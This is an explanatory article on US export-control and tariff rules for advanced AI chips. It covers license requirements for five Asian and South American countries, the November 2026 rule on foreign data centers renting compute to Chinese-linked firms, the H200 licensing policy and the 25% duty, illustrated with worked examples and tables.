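The ACM exception is for manufacturing. A Taiwanese company might use it to send H100s to an eligible factory in Malaysia that builds them into servers. It would not cover the sale of a finished server to a nearby data center, because the data center would be using the server rather than making it. It is also unavailable to companies with a Chinese headquarters or parent.

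Most other license exceptions are unavailable for the five newly covered countries, according to the National Law Review. ACA may not cover a gaming card going to Malaysia, since BIS wrote that exception for Country Groups D:1 and D:4.

Removing the AIA and LPP exceptions made little practical difference outside the five countries, because the worldwide license requirement disappeared at the same time. A seller does not need an exception to send a server to a Norwegian company if no license is required. Under LPP, a company in Malaysia, one of the five, could have received roughly 1,700 H100s a year without a license, but it now needs one for even a single server.

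BIS removed the data center version of its Validated End-User program, but the general program still lets approved recipients receive specified items without individual licenses.

### How BIS reviews an application

A presumption of approval means BIS normally grants a license unless it finds a reason to refuse. A presumption of denial means the reverse. In a case-by-case review, BIS starts without either presumption.

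| Where the item is going, or for whom | Review policy |
|---|---|
| D:1 and D:4 countries, and the UAE | Presumption of approval |
| Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil | Case by case |
| Macau and D:5 countries, and companies with a headquarters or ultimate parent there | Presumption of denial, except for certain slower chips going to China |

The exception for slower chips covers items with a TPP below 21,000 and total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. BIS adopted this policy in January 2026 for sales of chips such as the H200.

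In the table, Malaysia gets case-by-case review even though it borders neither China nor Russia. Kazakhstan borders both, but it was in the group with the more favorable presumption of approval when BIS created that group. BIS added the five countries because it suspected diversion there, whereas it covered Kazakhstan through a general national security list. If chips start moving through Kazakhstan instead, the review policy will be poorly matched to the risk.

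For the five countries, BIS also considers how effective the country's own export controls are and how well its government cooperates on enforcement, according to Steptoe. A Malaysian company with an excellent record could have trouble getting a license because of weaknesses in Malaysia's system that the company cannot fix. This gives the company a reason to press its government for stronger controls, which is presumably what BIS wants.

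### One server for four buyers in Malaysia

Suppose the eight Taiwan-made accelerators in the Taiwanese assembler's $350,000 server are H100s. The assembler has four possible buyers, all of whom want delivery in Malaysia. None is on the Entity List or plans a restricted use.

If the buyer is the Malaysian subsidiary of a US cloud company, and its ultimate parent has its headquarters in Seattle, the assembler does not need a license but must include the server in its monthly report. The assembler would need a license if it knew that the data center would rent Chinese companies enough computing power to require one under § 744.24, which has no exception for US cloud companies.

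The buyer is a Malaysian company with Malaysian owners, and it wants the server for its own research. The assembler needs a license because of the destination, and BIS will review the application case by case. The same sale would not have needed a license in October 2026.

The assembler needs a license to supply a Malaysian subsidiary of a Chinese company, because of both the destination and the Chinese parent. The application will likely face a presumption of denial.

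The H100's TPP of 15,832 and memory bandwidth of about 3,350 gigabytes a second are within the limits in the January 2026 policy. But Steptoe describes that policy as covering exports to end users in China, while A&O Shearman also includes entities headquartered there. The subsidiary is located and headquartered in Malaysia, so it fits neither description. The shipment from Taiwan is also a re-export rather than an export.

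If the buyer is a Malaysian reseller, the assembler cannot finish the checks until it knows whom the reseller will supply. If the reseller already has an order from the US cloud company's subsidiary, the subsidiary is the end user and the exclusion could apply. The assembler would then name both companies in its report. If the order came from the Chinese subsidiary, the headquarters rule would apply even though the assembler's contract is with a Malaysian company.

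A reseller may want to stock the server before it has a customer. The assembler then needs a license because the only known recipient is Malaysian, and it would have to apply without being able to tell BIS who will use the server. BIS could refuse, or it could require the reseller to get permission before reselling the server.

### Moving the server to Thailand

Suppose each buyer received the server lawfully and wants to send it to Thailand a year later. The server is still subject to the EAR, and the shipment is a new re-export. Each buyer is now the re-exporter, so it has to do the checks that the assembler did.

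| Company sending the server | Taiwan to Malaysia | Malaysia to Thailand |
|---|---|---|
| US cloud company, for its own data center | No license, but the assembler reports | No license, but the cloud company reports |
| Malaysian company, for its own office | License, case by case | New license, case by case |
| Chinese company's subsidiary, for its own office | License, presumption of denial | New license, presumption of denial |
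| Malaysian reseller | Depends on the customer | Depends on the Thai customer |

The Malaysian company's original license does not cover Thailand unless BIS included Thailand in it. This is true even though the company already owns the server and will keep using it for the same research.

A license requirement can also no longer apply when the server moves. If the Malaysian company sells it to a US company's subsidiary in Thailand, the exclusion applies and no license is needed on account of the destination. The Malaysian company then has to file the monthly report with BIS, which it may never have dealt with because the assembler could have obtained the original license.

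If the Malaysian company sent the server to its own office in Japan, § 742.6 would not require a license. The company would still have to check the conditions of the license under which it received the server, since BIS can use those conditions to restrict where the server goes next.

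## Chips in foreign data centers rented to Chinese companies

The checks described so far apply when someone ships or sells a server. A data center can also keep its servers and let customers use them over the internet. For example, a company in Shanghai can upload its data to a data center in Malaysia, train a model on the chips there and download the result. The industry calls this "infrastructure as a service" when the customer rents the machines and brings its own software.

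In 2009 BIS advised that "the service of providing computational capacity would not be subject to the EAR", reasoning that the provider sends the user no goods, software or technology. The advice is much older than the AI chip controls, but it was still widely cited when BIS changed its position in November 2026, according to WilmerHale.

After October 2023, a Chinese company needed a license to buy H100s for its own data center in Malaysia, but a Malaysian company could buy the same chips and rent them to it. The National Law Review reports that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand rose into lists of the top ten importers of AI chips as demand fell in China. These imports suggest a large rental business but do not measure it, because they also include chips for local and US companies and chips that smugglers later moved to China. US officials suspected such smuggling in the case of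 the Singaporean company Megaspeed.

The Wall Street Journal reported in November 2025 that the Indonesian telecom company Indosat had bought 32 Nvidia GB200 racks, containing about 2,300 chips in total, for use by INF Tech, a Shanghai AI company.

### The license requirement

Section 744.24 of the EAR now requires a license to export, re-export or transfer advanced chips to some data centers that serve companies with a headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or a D:5 country. The requirement applies if the sender knows the chips are going to a data center that provides, or will provide, access to more than 12,000,000 "aggregate TPP" to or for such companies. Aggregate TPP is the sum of the chips' individual TPPs.

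The requirement covers the same items as the one for Malaysia and the other four countries. It applies in every foreign country, and no license exception is available. BIS reviews applications case by case. It can also tell a company that a particular shipment needs a license because of the risk of this use, even if the company was unaware of that risk.

The requirement also applies to data centers that American cloud companies run abroad. But according to the National Law Review, chips in a data center in the United States have not been exported, so § 744.24 does not stop the operator from renting them to a company in China.

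H20s are not on the list of covered items, so a supplier doesn't need a license under § 744.24 to send them to a data center with Chinese customers. They probably don't count toward the threshold either, since WilmerHale describes the total as the sum of the advanced chips and listed equipment.

### What 12,000,000 TPP buys

BIS did not convert the threshold into hardware. The National Law Review did, using approximate figures for each product:

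| Hardware | TPP of one unit | Units needed to exceed the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| H100 | 15,832 | 758 |
| B200 | 36,000 | 334 |
| B300 | 54,000 | 223 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 574 |
| GB200 rack, with 72 B200s | 2,592,000 | 5 |
| GB300 rack, with 72 B300s | 3,888,000 | 4 |

The 32 racks in Indonesia come to about 83 million TPP, almost seven times the threshold.

WilmerHale calls the threshold "notably low" because the AI Diffusion Rule would have let a buyer receive more than twice as much without a license, but the two limits measure different things. The Bureau of Industry and Security defined the older limit, 26,900,000 TPP, as the total one recipient could receive in a calendar year without a license, so a buyer could have accumulated more each year. The new threshold counts only access for companies tied to China and the other listed countries. A data center with no such customers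 can install any number of chips without a license under § 744.24.

TPP measures speed, so the threshold limits how much computing power Chinese customers can have at one time, but not how long they can use it. The Chinese developer DeepSeek reported that training its V3 model, released in December 2024, took 2.788 million hours of chip time on Nvidia's H800, which is as fast as the H100 at this kind of work. On 757 H100s, just under the threshold, the same training would take about five months. V3 is now an old model, and developers of the newest models use far more computing power. The threshold therefore seriously hinders frontier training, but a company willing to wait can still train a substantial model without anyone needing a license.

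### Whose access counts

If two unrelated Chinese companies each rent 400 H100s from the same data center, neither is near the threshold alone, but together they have access to 800 chips. In WilmerHale's account, the threshold applies to the combined access of all covered companies. The preamble to the rule refers to access for "an entity", which gives an operator some basis for counting each customer separately. The combined total is the safer figure, particularly because separate totals would let a Chinese group divide its orders among subsidiaries to stay under the threshold.

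An operator also can't avoid the threshold by dividing the chips among "linked data centers", which share resources, balance workloads and replicate data "as a unified whole". Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that a digital connection is enough to link them. That description doesn't include common ownership, so two sites that one company owns but runs separately could have separate totals. Morrison Foerster suggests that operators with several sites consider separating the computing they provide to Chinese customers from the rest.

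A company in Beijing could still rent 7,500 H100s by getting 750 from each of ten unconnected operators, all of them below the threshold. Combining those chips for one large training run would be hard, and if the company managed it, BIS might say that the data centers were now linked. Answering users' questions is easier to divide, because separate groups of chips can run copies of the same model.

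#### Customers between the data center and China

The words "to or for" also cover indirect access. The preamble gives the example of a customer from another country that is training or helping to train models for a Chinese company, or "providing SI models to a D:5 company", as Holland & Knight quotes it.

The last of these could cover much ordinary business. Suppose a Singaporean developer rents 1,000 H100s in Norway, trains a translation model and sells it to customers in 30 countries, including a retailer in Shanghai. On a literal reading, the data center is giving access to a company that provides a model to a Chinese company, so all 1,000 chips count. A narrower reading would count only the computing done for the retailer, which might be a few chips' worth. The narrower reading better fits a rule about access to computing power, but the example doesn't support an operator who relies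 on it.

### Recommendation systems

A data center does not need a license under § 744.24 for computing it provides only for "commercial recommender systems", which rank, filter or suggest products, services or content based on factors such as a user's past behavior. A Chinese video app could use thousands of H100s in Norway to choose what its viewers see next, if someone files the required online report with BIS.

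BIS said these systems do not pose the same threat to national security. The exclusion also spares Chinese retailers and social media companies with customers worldwide from replacing a large part of their computing.

The system must be "exclusively designed and exclusively used" for this purpose, and it cannot incorporate a generative model, according to Legal 500's *Why BIS's New Remote-access Rule Turns Cloud Architecture Into An Export-control Issue* (2026). If the video app adds a feature that writes captions, the combined system may no longer qualify. The exclusion is hard to enforce because the same chips can rank videos during the day and train a chatbot at night. An operator that rents out bare machines may not be able to tell which task its customer is running.

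### What the seller must find out

Under Note 3 to § 744.24(a)(1), a chip seller whose customer is a data center must obtain information about how the data center checks its own customers, and be able to give that information to BIS. The checks must cover whether anyone located or headquartered in Macau or a D:5 country directly or indirectly owns or controls any of those customers.

This question is wider than the license requirement. If a Chinese investor owns 20% of a Norwegian company without controlling it, the data center should record the investor, but the company does not have a Chinese parent and its computing does not count. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) describes the requirement itself as covering companies that people in those countries own or control, but the wording that other law firms quote from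 the rule supports the headquarters and parent test. BIS asked about more than a company's headquarters and parent because it wanted to catch companies that restructure or spin off a business to lose their Chinese parent.

BIS's presumption of knowledge applies if the data center declines to answer or is "unable to provide" enough information. The seller then needs a license unless it resolves the doubt before shipping, for example by getting the missing ownership records from the data center's customers. Even an honest data center may be unable to provide the information, since its existing contracts may not give it the right to obtain it, as Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer notes.

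Whether a shipment is a violation depends on what the seller knows at the time of the transaction. If the seller ships chips to a data center that has no large Chinese customers and there is no sign that it will get any, a contract the data center signs with one a year later does not make the shipment a violation.

Sellers that ship chips without a license must warn the recipient that it will need BIS's authorization to put them to the restricted use later. Without that warning, a data center in Norway, for example, might not know that it needs authorization from a US agency before renting the chips to a new customer for that use.

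### When the Chinese customers want more

BIS says a change from a permitted use to a prohibited one is an in-country transfer, even if the chips stay in the same rack. The party holding the chips then needs a license, whether or not it took part in the original purchase.

Suppose a Norwegian data center has 2,000 H100s. Several Chinese companies have access to 500 of them in January 2027 and want 800 in February.

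| Access for Chinese companies | Aggregate TPP | License under § 744.24 |
|---|---|---|
| 500 H100s | 7,916,000 | Not required |
| 757 H100s | 11,984,824 | Not required |
| 800 H100s | 12,665,600 | Required |
| 500 in Norway and 300 at a linked site in Sweden | 12,665,600 | Required |
| 500 in Norway and 300 at an unlinked site in Sweden | 7,916,000 and 4,749,600 | Not required |
| 800, only for qualifying recommendation systems | 12,665,600 | Not required, but a report is |

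The operator could offer another 257 chips without a license. To offer all 300, it has to apply for a license first, but the company that sold it the servers doesn't have to do anything further.

The number of chips the contract allows matters, as well as the number actually used. If the Chinese companies are entitled to 800 chips whenever they want them, the operator is arguably already providing access to 800, even if they use only 500. An operator that lets customers expand their use automatically would need a technical cap to be sure of staying under the threshold.

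Crossing the threshold also affects the data center's chip purchases. The license requirement applies to chips going to a data center that "is providing or will provide" the restricted access, and that wording doesn't limit it to chips the Chinese customers will use. If the operator orders another 200 H100s for Norwegian hospitals, the supplier appears to need a license for those too. Operators therefore have a strong reason to put their Chinese customers in a separate building with its own network.

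### Services that began before the rule

Some data centers were already over the threshold when the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published the rule on 19 November 2026. BIS gave them 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a license if they wanted to continue. Under the rule's wording, applying by that date is not enough, so an operator that applied promptly could still miss the deadline if BIS had not yet decided.

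The Norwegian data center could not use this period for its February increase, because its Chinese customers were below the threshold in November. A data center that signed a contract for 2,000 H100s in October and switched them on in December is harder to classify. The deadline applies to data centers that were already "providing" the computing, which suggests that a signed contract alone does not qualify.

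An operator that misses the deadline and continues will "face future export restrictions". This threat is unusual because BIS normally says that acting without a required license is a violation. WilmerHale observes that the rule does not identify the prohibition that these licenses would lift. A data center that has rented the same chips to the same Chinese company since 2025 has not changed their use, so there is no obvious in-country transfer to license. BIS may have chosen this threat because it could certainly stop the operator from getting more chips.

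### Whether BIS has the authority

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the government control exports, re-exports and in-country transfers of items, no matter who carries them out. It also lets the government control certain activities, but only those of US persons and only for a short list of concerns, such as weapons of mass destruction and foreign military intelligence. A Norwegian company that rents computing power to a Chinese retailer is not a US person, so the Act covers the rental only if BIS treats it as a transfer of the chips.

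BIS calls the new control a "logical extension" of existing controls. Its argument is strongest when someone ships a chip, because the shipment is plainly an export or re-export, and BIS has long required licenses based on how the recipient will use an item.

The case is more doubtful when the use changes later. BIS can point out that an item's end use can change without the item moving, as when a Norwegian factory buys a machine tool to make car parts and then starts making missile parts with it. The data center's operator can reply that it bought the chips to rent out and still rents them out, and that only the customer has changed, who never possesses the chips. The 2009 advice supports the operator, since BIS treated computing capacity as a service and not as a transfer.

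BIS's position is weakest on services that were already running, where even the customer is the same.

Congress has considered settling the matter with the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend the 2018 Act to foreign adversaries' use of controlled technology through cloud services. BIS advocated for the bill, and WilmerHale infers that the agency thought it needed the change. The bill had some bipartisan support but had not become law when BIS issued the rule.

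Opponents of the rule would argue that BIS asked Congress for a power, did not get it and then used it anyway. This is awkward for BIS but does not decide the case, because agencies often support bills that confirm powers they believe they already have, and courts give little weight to failed bills when they interpret an earlier law. The 2009 advice is stronger evidence against BIS because the agency was explaining its own regulations.

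A court may not rule on this for a long time. The 2018 Act exempts BIS from most of the ordinary procedures for challenging a federal agency's rules, so a judge might first consider the question when a company contests a penalty. Suing to keep one group of customers would also be risky for most data center operators, because they need more American chips and BIS licenses the exports.

### The claim about the 2023 rule

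BIS also says that renting out a data center's computing power has required a license since 2023 if a covered company is the "exclusive or primary" remote user, with more than 50% of the total. It bases this on its reading of the headquarters rule in § 744.23(a)(3).

The National Law Review treats this as a retroactive ban. The 2023 text did not mention remote users, and in the same rule BIS asked the public how it should deal with Chinese companies' access to chips through cloud services. That would be a strange question if the rule already covered the largest of those companies. BIS could answer that it was asking only about companies that use less than half of a data center, but it did not say so at the time.

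A company facing a penalty for a rental in 2024 would therefore have a good argument that it had no fair notice of what the rule meant. The argument is weaker if a Chinese company chose the chips, paid for them in advance and was always going to be the only user, because the data center operator then looks like a buyer acting for the Chinese company.

The older rule can apply to much smaller rentals than the new one, and with worse prospects for a license:

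| One Chinese company's use | Share of the data center | Aggregate TPP | Rule that applies | Review policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 of 900 H100s | 56% | 7,916,000 | § 744.23(a)(3), on BIS's reading | Presumption of denial |
| 5,000 of 20,000 H100s | 25% | 79,160,000 | § 744.24 | Case by case |

The company in the second row has ten times the computing power and a better chance of approval. The result can also depend on whether a single building or the whole campus counts as the data center. If a Chinese company rents all of one building on a campus of four identical ones, it uses 100% of the building but only 25% of the campus.

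## Bringing chips into the United States and sending them out again

The EAR do not require a license for ordinary imports, so a factory in Taiwan can send an AI server to Texas without asking BIS, although the importer still has to clear customs. Once the server arrives, it is subject to the EAR for as long as it stays in the country, even if every part of it came from abroad. Sending it out again is a new export, and the exporter has to go through all the license checks.

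### Trade zones and transit

A foreign trade zone is a site on US soil, often a warehouse near a port, that customs law treats as outside the country for import duties. A company can store goods there and pay duty only if the goods enter the domestic market. The Bureau of Industry and Security still treats goods in a trade zone as inside the United States, so they are subject to the EAR, as are goods in transit through the country.

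A stop in the United States can therefore bring a product under the EAR. The $200,000 inspection machine from the de minimis examples had 15% US content, so a builder in Mexico could ship it to Shanghai without the EAR applying. If the builder stores the machine in a Los Angeles trade zone on the way, the shipment from Los Angeles is an export, and the de minimis rule covers only re-exports. The export may still not need a license, but the builder has to check the machine's own ECCN, the buyer and the use.

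Transit through the United States makes less difference for a server containing AI chips, because the server is normally subject to the EAR already. A company that sends H100 servers from Taiwan to Brazil generally needs a license whether or not the plane stops in Miami. But a US stop can change how BIS reviews an application, and it is now essential for one class of chips going to China.

### The H200 policy

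In December 2025 President Trump said the United States would let Nvidia sell its H200 to approved customers in China. BIS announced the licensing policy on 13 January 2026 in *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026), which also named AMD's MI325X. Under the Federal Register text (2026), BIS reviews an application case by case if the chip has a TPP below 21,000 and total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second, and the end user is in China or Macau. The H200 has the same TPP as the H100 but faster memory.

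This applies only to exports from the United States. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, and a direct shipment from there to Shanghai is a re-export, for which BIS still presumes denial. BIS also presumes denial for a Chinese company's subsidiary in a third country, such as the Malaysian one in the earlier example.

To get case-by-case review, the exporter has to certify or show that:

- the US market has enough of the chip, so that exports will not delay any US customer's order for any of the exporter's advanced chips
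- production for China will not take foundry capacity from similar or better chips for US users
- exports to China and Macau will not exceed 50% of what US customers have received for use in the United States
- the chips are not for a military or weapons use, and no party is on the Entity List
- the buyer checks its own customers and has physical security at the site
- an independent US laboratory will test every shipment before it leaves.

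The supply conditions are demanding. An exporter must certify that making H200s for export will not disadvantage any American customer, at a time when most buyers of AI chips are waiting for deliveries. Nvidia's H200 and its newer Blackwell chips come from closely related TSMC processes, so a production line making one could often make the other. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau* warns exporters that making these certifications is risky.

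BIS measures the 50% cap in total TPP, from the chip's first US deliveries up to the date of the application. The introduction to the rule refers to shipments instead, but for a single model the result is the same. If US customers had received a million H200s, up to half a million could go to China. A chip designed only for China could never qualify, because US customers would have received none. Nvidia therefore couldn't repeat its H20 approach of designing a chip for China, at least with chips fast enough to fall under 3A090.

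#### Customers who use the chips remotely

A Chinese cloud company may buy the chips and rent them out. The exporter must give BIS a list of intended remote users who are in, or have a parent company in, China, Macau, Russia or five other countries. The cloud company must also agree not to transfer the weights of models trained on the chips to any undisclosed party unless BIS authorizes it. BIS can therefore restrict particular weights even though it no longer has a general control on model weights.

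Most of this information comes from the buyer. BIS says it will routinely check the certifications, but an American exporter has few ways to find out who is using a server in Beijing a year after delivery.

#### The laboratory test

The laboratory must have its headquarters in the United States and no financial interest in the sale beyond its fee. It confirms that the chip's TPP, memory and connections are no better than the application states. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* describes the test as verifying performance and security, but under the regulation it covers only technical capabilities. A passing result shows that a box contains H200s rather than faster chips, but not who will use them.

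The laboratory can test a sample it chooses from each batch, but the whole batch still has to come to the United States because the favorable policy covers only exports from there. A qualified laboratory in Taiwan could presumably run the same tests more cheaply. Sending the chips through the United States makes more sense given the import duty that Trump proclaimed the day after BIS announced the policy.

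### The 25% duty

The duty took effect on 15 January 2026, the same day as the licensing policy. The Federal Register's *Adjusting Imports of Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Their Derivative Products* (2026) sets two narrow performance bands. The first, which includes the H200, covers a TPP between 14,000 and 17,500 with memory bandwidth between 4,500 and 5,000 gigabytes a second. The second, which includes the MI325X, covers a TPP between 20,800 and 21,100 with memory bandwidth between 5,800 and 6,200 gigabytes a second.

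The bands are much narrower than the limits in the licensing policy:

| Chip | TPP | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | Within the limits for case-by-case review | Within a duty band |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 15,832 | 3,350 | Yes | No |
| H200 | 15,832 | 4,800 | Yes | Yes |
| AMD MI300X | 20,919 | 5,300 | Yes | No |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 6,000 | Yes | Yes |
| B200 | 36,000 | 8,000 | No | No |

An exporter could therefore bring H100s to the United States, test them and apply to send them to China without paying the 25%.

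The duty also covers products that contain a chip in one of the bands, if the products fall under tariff headings 8471.50, 8471.80 or 8473.30. These headings are for computer processing units, other computer units and computer parts, so they include most servers and accelerator boards. They don't include heading 8542, under which bare chips normally enter, or the headings for cars and robots. The importer pays duty on the value of the whole product, so the duty on a $350,000 server with $250,000 of H200s is $87,500, rather than the $62,500 that would be due on the chips alone.

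#### Uses that are exempt

The importer does not pay the duty on products for:

- US data centers, meaning facilities that need more than 100 megawatts of new power for AI
- repairs or replacements performed in the United States
- research and development in the United States
- startups
- consumer products outside data centers, including gaming, workstations and cars
- civil industry outside data centers, including factory robots
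- US government bodies and other public sector users.

The Secretary of Commerce can exempt other uses that help the US technology supply chain.

White & Case's *President Trump orders narrowly targeted 25% Section 232 tariff* is mostly right that the duty falls on chips and products not intended for use in the United States, but the duty can also apply to some imports for domestic use. For example, a large bank that imports H200 servers for its own 20-megawatt data center in Ohio does not meet the data center definition and is not a startup, so it would owe the duty unless it could claim another exemption.

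The rate may not be permanent. The proclamation required the Secretary to report on the data center chip market by 1 July 2026 so that the president could decide whether to change the duty. It also raised the prospect of broader semiconductor tariffs later. Importers need to check the tariff schedule in force on the day their goods enter.

### A $1 million shipment

Suppose a company in Taiwan ships H200 boards with a customs value of $1 million to a laboratory in California for testing. The boards then go to a licensed buyer in Shanghai.

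25% × $1,000,000 = $250,000

The importer owes this duty when the boards enter the United States, even though they are going on to China (Troutman Pepper Locke, 2026). None of the exemptions applies, because testing a finished product before delivery hardly counts as research, and the other listed uses must all take place in the United States.

Customs normally refunds up to 99% of the duty on imported goods that a company later exports. This refund, called drawback, would have returned $247,500. Trump excluded it, so the boards cost $1.25 million before freight and testing. The route matters as well:

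| What the company does with the boards | BIS review | Duty |
|---|---|---|
| Enters them in the United States, tests them and exports them to China | Case by case | $250,000 |
| Ships them straight from Taiwan to China | Presumption of denial | None |
| Tests them in a US trade zone and exports them to China from there | Probably a presumption of denial | None |
| Enters them for a 200-megawatt AI data center in Texas | No license | None |

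The problem in the third row is the location of the test. BIS requires testing in the "customs territory" of the United States, and for duty purposes a trade zone is outside it. Without that requirement, an exporter could have satisfied BIS by testing in a zone and avoided the 25% duty.

Another possible route is a customs procedure for goods imported temporarily for testing, under a bond promising to export them. The importer normally pays no duty. The proclamation preserves the chapter of the tariff schedule that contains this procedure, so on a literal reading the procedure might cover an H200 tested in a laboratory for a week. But it does not cover goods imported for sale, and customs officials could say that boards that already have a buyer in Shanghai are imported for sale. *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy* (2026) presumes that importers first pay the duty on chips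 arriving for the test.

#### Whether it is 25% of the sale

The 25% charge on these sales is legally a duty on the customs value of an import, though news reports often describe it as the US government taking a share of Nvidia's revenue. Customs value is usually the price in the sale that brings the goods to the United States, which may be much lower than the price in China. If a contract manufacturer sells the boards to Nvidia's US company for $400,000 and Nvidia sells them to the Chinese buyer for $1 million, the duty could be $100,000, or 10% of the final price. Customs officials can question a price between related companies, so the duty depends on who sells to whom.

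The government probably designed the duty this way because the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, so it could not directly charge Nvidia for shipping chips to China. An opponent could argue that the duty indirectly taxes exports, because the chips enter the country only to satisfy BIS. The government could reply that the duty applies to imports whether or not they leave again, as with the Ohio bank. The exemptions weaken that reply because they cover most American uses. But a company that wants licenses from the Commerce Department has little reason to challenge the duty in court.

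### Licenses, deliveries and China's response

The United States has approved far more H200 sales than have reached mainland China. It approved ten Chinese companies as buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, according to a Reuters report carried by Republic World (*Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*). Reuters also reported that those three had permission to buy more than 400,000 chips. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, gives an allowance of up to 100,000 per company, or at most 300,000 for the three, so at least one of the two figures is wrong or out of date.

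Some approvals are hard to reconcile with the customer checks. Cybernews' *Nvidia H200 chips approved for Chinese firms linked to sanctioned entities* relays a New York Times investigation of an approved buyer called New Matrix. Reporters found an empty building at its address northwest of Beijing, and corporate records linked its owners to a private equity firm that the US government had restricted. Two analysts thought the company might be a front. BIS did not necessarily break its own rule, because the certification excludes listed parties and military users but not every company connected to one. But an exporter has to describe the physical security at the buyer's site, and it is unclear how it could have done so for an empty building.

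Few H200 chips went to China in the first half of the year. On 14 July Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress there had been "minimal exports of any H200s to China so far", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). By then the main obstacle was the Chinese government, which wants companies to depend less on American technology and which also decides case by case what to let in. In July its officials reportedly told companies they could buy limited numbers of H200s for training models but should favor Chinese chips for running them.

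ByteDance and Tencent received their first deliveries in August. Most of the licensed chips had to stay in Hong Kong, which lacks the electricity to run them, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China*. BIS treats Hong Kong as part of China, so under US law a chip there has already reached China. Chinese customs treats Hong Kong as separate from the mainland, and Beijing can hold the chips at that border.

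In early November, two unnamed sources told Reuters that about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong, according to CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*. One source said several large internet companies had each received about 10,000.

The 600,000 figure does not fit well with Nvidia's accounts. The company reported $2.4 billion in sales of licensed Hopper chips, a family that includes the H200, to China for the quarter that ended on 25 October. At $30,000 each, that is 80,000 chips. For 600,000, the average price would have to be $4,000. Kessler's testimony makes large sales in earlier quarters unlikely. Nvidia may not yet have recorded some of the chips as sold, or the sources may be wrong. If the figure is right and all the chips had licenses, the 50% cap implies that US customers had received at least 1.2 million.

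On 17 November Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive, said the company was no longer shipping licensed Hopper products to China. Nvidia also left them out of its sales forecast (Betz, 2026, *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval*). She gave no reason on the earnings call, but in a later television interview she said Nvidia had stopped shipping the H200 to anyone, according to Minval Politika's *Nvidia больше не поставляет в Китай ИИ-чипы H200*, a second-hand account in Russian. If that is accurate, the halt may have more to do with the product's age than with the licensing arrangement. BIS's limits would still exclude the H200's replacements, because Blackwell chips such as the B200 are too fast.

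Chinese demand for Nvidia's chips continues. By the end of October, a server with eight H200s cost more than 6 million yuan (about $900,000) in mainland China, roughly three times the price a year earlier, according to one of Reuters' sources. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than 3 million of Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, which are slow enough to comply with the export rules.

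### Repairs, replacements and loans

Accelerators fail, and sending one to the United States for repair is an import, so the owner needs no BIS license for that trip. The return trip is an export. Suppose a Malaysian company sends a faulty H200 to a repair shop in Texas:

| Step | BIS license | US import duty |
|---|---|---|
| The faulty H200 goes from Malaysia to Texas | Not required | None, under the repair exemption |
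| The shop sends the same H200 back after repairing it | Required, unless an exception applies | Not applicable |
| The shop sends another H200 in its place | Required, unless an exception applies | Depends on how that H200 entered the United States |
| The shop sends a faster B200 in its place | Required | Not applicable if the B200 was already in the country |

License Exception Servicing and Replacement of Parts and Equipment (RPL) can cover the second and third steps. It allows one replacement for each faulty part, but no upgrades or spares. BIS left RPL available for advanced chips in 2023 when it ruled out most other exceptions. Because the November 2026 rule changed the exceptions and added Malaysia to the license requirement, the shop should check the restrictions in § 740.2 first. A seller can avoid the problem by asking BIS to include repairs and replacements in the original license.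 The shop also cannot service an accelerator that it knows was exported unlawfully.

If the shop imported the replacement H200 from Taiwan for this purpose, the import may not qualify for the exemption from the 25% duty. The exemption covers repairs and replacements "performed in the United States", which fits a shop that installs a new part in the customer's board in Texas. It fits less well if the shop merely forwards a new board to Malaysia in exchange for the broken one. A broad reading would let a seller avoid the duty by describing ordinary foreign sales as replacements.

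#### Taking a server abroad temporarily

Sending a chip abroad on loan or for a trade show is still an export. An American company can usually take an H200 server to a fair in Oslo without a license because Norway is not a destination that requires one. For a fair in Singapore, the exclusion for US-headquartered recipients should apply if the company's own staff receive and use the server, but the company has to include the server in its monthly report.

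The company would need a license for Shanghai. License Exception Temporary Imports, Exports, Reexports, and Transfers (TMP) covers many goods that come back within a year, but BIS did not leave it available for advanced chips going to China. During a week at a trade show, someone could copy data from a server or remove its accelerators.

When the server returns to the United States, customs can admit it free of duty as "US goods returned" if nobody has improved it abroad. Despite its name, the provision also covers foreign-made goods that come back within three years of leaving the United States. The proclamation keeps it available for products in the 25% bands.

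If a foreign workshop repairs the goods, the importer normally pays duty only on the value of the repair. For a $2,000 repair to a $30,000 H200, the duty is at most $500. If the workshop sends a new H200 in exchange, the duty could be $7,500, because the new chip is a different article. The importer would often owe nothing in either case, because the chip would go to a large data center or another exempt user.

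### Foreign products with American chips inside

Export controls and import duties depend on different facts. The share of US parts in a foreign-built product can determine whether the EAR apply to it abroad, but customs officials base duties on what the product is, where it counts as having been made and what it is worth. An American chip inside may therefore not ease the product's entry into the United States, although some sellers assume it will.

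If the Mexican server builder sells a $350,000 H200 server to the Ohio bank, the 25% duty applies even though a Californian company designed the chips. Customs law lets an importer subtract from the dutiable value any American-made components that a foreign factory assembled into the product without otherwise changing them. If the server's $250,000 of accelerators came from a US factory and qualified, the duty would apply to the remaining $100,000 and come to $25,000. Chips made in Taiwan from an American design don't qualify for this deduction.

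The semiconductor duty does not cover an imported car with an Nvidia computer, because the car's tariff heading is not on the list, but the separate US duties on cars can apply. The car may also be barred altogether under a rule on connected vehicles that BIS issued in January 2025. BIS issued it under its powers over foreign technology in US communications networks, which are separate from the EAR. The rule bans the import and sale of passenger vehicles with certain Chinese or Russian software for automated driving or outside communications, starting with model year 2027. A similar ban on communications hardware begins with model year 2030.

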